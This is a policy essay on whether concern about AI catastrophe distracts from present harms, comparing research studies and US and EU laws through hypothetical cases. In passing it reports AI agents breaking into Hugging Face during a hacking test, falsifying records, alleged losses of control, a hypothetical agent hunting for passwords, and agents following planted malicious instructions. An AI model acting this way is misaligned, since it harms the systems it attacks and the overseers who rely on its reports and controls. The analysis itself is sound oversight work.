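Six of the seven changes are increases, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's title does not suggest this result, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, whereas participants in the earlier studies rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

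The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from the result that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, more cautiously, told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because a person filling in rating scales can worry about everything at once, but a committee with time for six hearings, a foundation with a fixed budget or an editor with one front page has to choose. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which suggests that they were not weighing extinction against misinformation as a legislator would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple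 version of the distraction claim but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Experts' concerns are spread across several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three areas of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality. Public debate may be less balanced. *WHO and artificial intelligence* reports that it largely repeats "strong" narratives about AI, but that category includes any story in which AI transforms the world, so the finding is weak evidence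 about stories of extinction in particular.

Some people who fear catastrophe, including Alexander, have the opposite worry, that weak claims about everyday harms could discredit warnings about superintelligence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their message testing addresses what gets people's attention, but not whether catastrophe then seems less serious to them. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help answer that question, because one group read only about immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi discuss only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

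### Two fields that seldom meet

Researchers who study present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and those who study the control of advanced systems usually call theirs AI safety. The two groups mostly ignore each other in their papers, though they quarrel in the press.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. About 95% of the papers did little of either. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's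 approach outright. Only 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's approach, though this was roughly four times the share of safety papers that did.

These small categories are approximate. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved partly because they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

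Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also warn that contact between the two fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. Their own results weaken this warning. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general. Their keyword method also showed that 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects.

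Neither study examined funding. Researchers in two fields can ignore each other's papers and still compete for the same grants, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be a main cause of the hostility that does exist. The results show that the fields are separate, which is compatible with talk of catastrophe distracting from present harms but is not evidence that it does.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

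If present harms make a catastrophe more likely, people who fear the catastrophe have their own reason to reduce those harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that some present harms have this effect. An existential risk factor, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, is something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers.

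Some writers describe several ways existing AI could lead to disaster without superintelligence. Recommendation systems spread misinformation and deepen political division, which makes it harder to organize vaccination in a pandemic or agree on climate policy. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. An AI arms race could raise the risk of nuclear war and lead developers to neglect safety while they build more general systems.

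To use invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century were 1%, and misinformation spread by AI raised it by a tenth, AI would have added 0.1 percentage points of risk even if no AI system had a misaligned goal. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no numbers, and they describe their conclusions about which routes matter most as highly uncertain. Some links in these routes are also weak, as the mixed evidence on whether social media feeds increase polarization suggests.

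The argument also covers fewer harms than people who want to unite the two concerns might hope. The paper's diagram of causes has no line for biased medical or hiring software. An existential risk factor matters because of the disaster it could contribute to, so a harm that contributes to none would get lower priority, however badly it hurt people. People who think the patients missed by the hospital program deserved help for their own sake will find this an odd reason to help them.

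In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a catastrophe made mainly of present harms. She calls the paperclip story "decisive" risk, in which one very powerful system causes a sudden disaster. Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to know what is true, hackers use household devices as weapons, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. This catastrophe does not depend on the five premises of the misalignment parables, since no single machine has to plan it or resist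 being switched off.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered, so the example is better evidence that a crisis can spread than that it can cause permanent collapse. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that complexity is an advantage because it makes the model more realistic and encourages better monitoring. That is a good reason to monitor, but the model is still hard to disprove because almost any harm can count as contributing to catastrophe.

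Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk is most useful for choosing remedies. Decisive risk calls for central control of the most advanced AI development, similar to nuclear weapons control. Accumulative risk calls for many bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh wants both kinds of oversight. She distinguishes the causes of the two risks but argues that the worst outcome could be the same.

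Swoboda and colleagues examine a more ambitious argument. It holds that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human carelessness, ignorance or malice, and that because people should reduce these failings anyway, there is little need for separate work on superintelligence. They answer that someone has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, advice to reduce human failings is too vague to act on.

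### Who gets to call their work "AI safety"?

How people define "AI safety" can affect whose research a safety fund supports and whom a government invites to a safety summit. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By this definition, work on bias and privacy qualifies as fully as work on rogue superintelligence. They object to the narrower usage, common among researchers and organizations in the field, that ties the term to catastrophic harms from future systems.

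One of their reasons is that the two kinds of harm can have the same source. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things. They also warn that a narrow definition lets companies advertise their concern for safety while resisting rules about the harms they cause now. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places.

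Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that under the broad definition, catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and each project would have to compete on how much harm it prevents. But people disagree about how to measure that. Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 lives and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Researchers on existential risk often reason this way, while others distrust any calculation that depends on such a tiny probability. Grant committees would still face this disagreement under the broad definition.

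People in both camps would rather keep catastrophe and present harms separate. Kasirzadeh quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, whose central concern is that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Someone who thinks this likely may feel that a field that also covers privacy and toxic language has lost its purpose. Roytburg and Miller also report the practical complaint that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to build into a training process.

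Some ethics researchers say that fears about loss of control assume AI systems work much better than they do. The break-in at Hugging Face has weakened that argument where AI agents are concerned, though plenty of simpler software still fails at its basic job. Other ethics researchers think that working with safety researchers would make a story they consider harmful seem more respectable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more contact, but accept that a forced merger could dilute both lines of research, and that separate groups may notice different things.

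### Agreement without shared reasons

People who focus on catastrophe and people who focus on present harms can support the same measure for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that they rely on such agreements, called incompletely theorized agreements, when a dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem cannot wait. For example, both groups could support a bill limiting systems that secretly shape people's beliefs, one because companies already exploit their users and the other because a future government could use such systems to fix its values in place forever.

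Stix and Maas think a divided field has less influence. They contrast the public quarrels over nanotechnology in the early 2000s with the scientists who united against missile defences and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence, since fields may unite when their problem is easier. Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose may break down when circumstances change, because its members never settled what it was for. They add that it may end a debate that would have led to a better policy, or commit nobody to anything if it rests on a phrase like "responsible AI".

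People can cooperate on a policy that addresses two harms without conflating them, which would mean treating them as one kind of harm even though their causes or remedies differ. Access for outside investigators helped expose both the bias in the hospital program and why AI agents attacked Hugging Face. But the hospital program needed a new prediction target, while OpenAI has to change what its training rewards. A legislator can support outside access for both reasons, but expecting a bias audit to detect reward-seeking would conflate the two harms.

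Sometimes two harms share a cause. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions, for example, can both come from a model's training text, and removing the relevant text may reduce both. But a remedy for one harm can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have made the models more biased against marginalized groups. A joint team would still need to test for each harm separately.

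Their survey of papers also suggests that a paper's attitude toward the other field is a poor guide to where the two fields could agree. Only one of the 21 ethics papers that tried to connect the fields addressed public oversight with real authority, which includes auditing and incident reporting. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that rejected AI safety's approach outright addressed it, as did 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to connect the fields. The numbers are small, but some critics who reject AI safety's approach seem to want much the same oversight as the people they criticize.

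## What happens when law uses one vocabulary for different harms?

Once a bill becomes law, its definitions determine which companies have duties and which failures they must report, whatever reasons people had for supporting it. Two imaginary cases help compare the main laws. In one, an employer screens job applicants with a program that puts forward 40% of the men and 24% of the equally qualified women. In the other, a developer is testing an AI agent when the agent breaks into another company's computers, steals passwords and does $20 million of damage, but nobody is hurt.

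### What counts as a catastrophe?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered at about five to eight.

In AGORA's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading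 the control of its developer or user.

The law puts several kinds of harm under one name but gives each its own clause. These harms include misuse, such as helping someone build a weapon, and the system's own conduct, such as evading control. The clause on cyberattacks excludes attacks that people closely supervise. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was far above the $1 billion threshold, but people planned and ran it. It would probably fall outside the clause even if they had used a frontier model throughout.

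The definition also leaves out the parables' explanation of why a machine goes wrong. It includes two of the five premises, resistance to correction (in the clause on evading control) and power (in the size of the harm). Nobody has to prove that the model had a wrong goal, which is sensible because investigators may not be able to establish what a language model's goal was.

New York and Illinois adopted the same definition. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, specifies that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026.

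### Must anyone report the break-in?

If the agent runs on a frontier model and its developer is large enough, SB 53 imposes some duties before anything goes wrong. The developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months.

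But the developer may not have to report the break-in. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, loss of control and tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), count only if they lead to death or injury. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, seems to require the casualties or losses in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A break-in that costs $20 million and injures nobody fits none of these.

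The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. An agent that broke into a system and then falsified its own records might qualify. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. That test was designed to measure hacking, and lawyers could argue about whether it was also designed to elicit deception.

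The gap arises because the law uses the same threshold for two purposes. In the framework, it determines which possible disasters developers should prepare for, and a high threshold makes sense there. In the reporting rule, it largely determines which real events officials learn about, but they will probably already know about an accident that has killed more than 50 people.

When an incident qualifies, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, so the company that was attacked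 could too, but officials don't have to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and outsiders will see only anonymized annual summaries.

An early New York State Senate print of the bill had a broader reporting rule. A frontier model doing something on its own that no user had asked for could count as a safety incident. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but did not have to cause that harm. The imaginary break-in would very likely have qualified. The final act uses California's list instead.

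### Who protects the rejected applicant?

None of these three laws covers the hiring program's discrimination, even if the program runs on a frontier model. If it unlawfully cost 100,000 women $15,000 each in lost pay, the losses would total $1.5 billion and still fall outside the laws. Lowering the threshold to one victim and one dollar would not change this, because discrimination is not a weapon, a cyberattack, one of the listed crimes or an escape from control.

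Colorado passed a law aimed at this problem in 2024. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that organizations using high-risk AI would have had to assess its impact, run risk-management programs and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. Musk's company xAI challenged it, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*.

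The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The employer must then tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the program played. The applicant can ask to correct false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The developer must tell the employer about the program's known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it.

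Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and both the employer and the developer can be liable for it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that they cannot shift this liability to each other by contract. But the new law does not require a bias audit, or a report to the state when a program turns out to discriminate.

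This matters because discrimination of this kind shows up only in the figures for a whole group. A rejected woman may learn which program assessed her and what kinds of data it used, but nobody has to tell her that it put forward 40% of the men and 24% of the women. The right to correct data would not help much either. In the hospital case, the records were accurate and the program was predicting the wrong thing, and Colorado's right of correction does not extend to predictions or scores. (That program might escape most of the law anyway, since hospitals covered by federal health-privacy rules generally owe patients only a general notice that they use such technology.)

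Enforcement is likely to be light at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Choosing a poor proxy is seldom intentional. Crenshaw still thought the plan gave businesses too little certainty, and asked for at least a year after the final rules before any duties begin. The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules.

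California also keeps the two subjects apart. Its privacy regulations contain separate rules for automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's law, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

### One European law, two sets of duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both cases under different headings. It classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. A general-purpose model may carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

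The high-risk rules require the hiring program's developer to check its data for bias, design the program so that people can oversee it, and keep technical records. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the program. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination may have to be reported to a national authority, generally within 15 days. None of the American laws discussed here has an equivalent rule.

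These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Europe's ordinary discrimination laws still apply in the meantime, but without the duties that would help people detect a biased program.

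The duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the model. These duties might not cover the imaginary break-in, because the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The American laws are clearer on this point because they expressly cover internal use.

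Recital 110 of the Act, part of the introduction that helps courts interpret the law, groups the harms together again. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias and discrimination. The first draft of the code of practice included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The final code requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It leaves discrimination among the other risks to consider.

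The table compares how the laws apply to the two cases.

| Law | Discriminatory hiring program | Agent that breaks in | Deadline for required reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Framework applies; report doubtful | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Not covered | Framework applies; report doubtful | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not covered | Framework applies from 2028; report doubtful | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |
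| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation and human review | Not covered | None | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Systemic-risk duties, if the model is on the market | 15 days for hiring; without undue delay for models | Not for hiring software |

### What would an audit look for?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An independent auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. For the imaginary program, the rate for women divided by the rate for men is 24/40, or 0.6. The city sets no pass mark, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

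Now suppose the employer replaces the program with an agent that puts forward the same applicants but also searches the company's network for an administrator's password. The audit still gives a ratio of 0.6. If the agent selected men and women at the same rate, the ratio would be 1, whether or not it searched for passwords. A bias audit cannot detect loss of control because it examines only the agent's decisions about applicants. Likewise, testers who tried to provoke an agent into escaping might correctly conclude that it stays contained, and never notice that it rejects too many women.

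*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois goes further than California and New York by becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report material departures from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the developer follow its own framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

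This is mainly an audit of the company, so it may not detect a dangerous model either. If a developer promises in its framework to keep monitors on during hacking tests, an auditor could check the records and discover that somebody turned them off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. If the developer made no such promise, the auditor may find nothing wrong. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, under which companies must disclose the facts and investors judge for themselves. Someone still has to test how the model behaves, and the audit makes it harder for a company to falsely claim that it did.

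### From "safety" to "security"

Governments have also renamed bodies that do such tests. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the announcement, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

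Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. His concern is reasonable, because officials who test advanced models are well placed to notice when those models discriminate. But Britain has other bodies that can look for discrimination. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published audits of AI recruitment tools that led to almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. Dropping bias from one institute's remit does less damage if a regulator has the powers and staff to deal with it.

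The institute kept working on loss of control after it dropped the word "safety". In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that began with £15 million. A year later its own agents attacked a real software project, and it investigated what it called "alignment failures". It has also worked on subjects other than weapons and crime. Its researchers led *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), a series of experiments on how chatbots change political opinions, with nearly 77,000 participants.

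The American institute's renaming was more political. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to help companies develop standards, test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. Three months earlier, Wired had reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". One researcher told the magazine that discriminatory algorithms could now go unchecked.

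CAISI has continued to test models, and in September 2025 it reported that agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The evaluation also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Foreign political bias therefore remained part of the work in Washington, but fairness to job applicants did not become a priority.

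### Too broad or too narrow?

Some people who worry about catastrophe fear that broad definitions weaken the law by adding opponents and spreading officials' attention too thinly. Events in two states offer some support for this. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois House passed its catastrophic-risk bill by 110 votes to none, whereas Colorado replaced its much broader law before it took effect. But the number of companies affected may explain the difference better than the vocabulary does. The Illinois law imposes its main duties on a handful of very large developers, while Colorado's would have applied to employers, landlords and banks across the state.

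Narrow definitions have not protected catastrophic-risk laws from being weakened either. The California and New York bills were about catastrophe from the start and left out discrimination, but legislators still weakened the duties in them. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that required audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. An early print of New York's bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final act has no such ban and caps the first fine at $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also dropped outside audits and protections for whistleblowers.

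Europe's code of practice is better evidence that a broad legal category can cause trouble. A company that had to assess discrimination, disinformation and loss of control together as "systemic risk" could spend most of its effort on whichever was easiest to measure. The drafters avoided this by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. A broad law can therefore work if its detailed rules separate the harms, though Europe has yet to show that it can enforce both sets of duties.

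The argument that narrow definitions leave gaps is stronger because it follows from the wording of the laws. An agent could break into a series of companies, at a cost of $20 million each time, and its developer would not have to file an incident report under any of the three state laws. An employer in Colorado could reject thousands of women because of a bad proxy without having to tell the state. The first gap also deprives officials of early evidence about catastrophe. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 temporary losses of control during testing, and a regulator would learn more from those incidents than by waiting for a fatal one.

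Each gap needs its own rule, and adding discrimination to the definition of catastrophic risk would close neither. The frontier laws could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a real computer system, regardless of the damage. New York's abandoned wording came close to this while remaining a rule about catastrophic risk, since the event had to be evidence of greater danger. Officials would receive more reports, some of them trivial, and would need staff who could tell which were serious. Colorado would need a rule requiring employers to calculate selection rates for each group and report large disparities.
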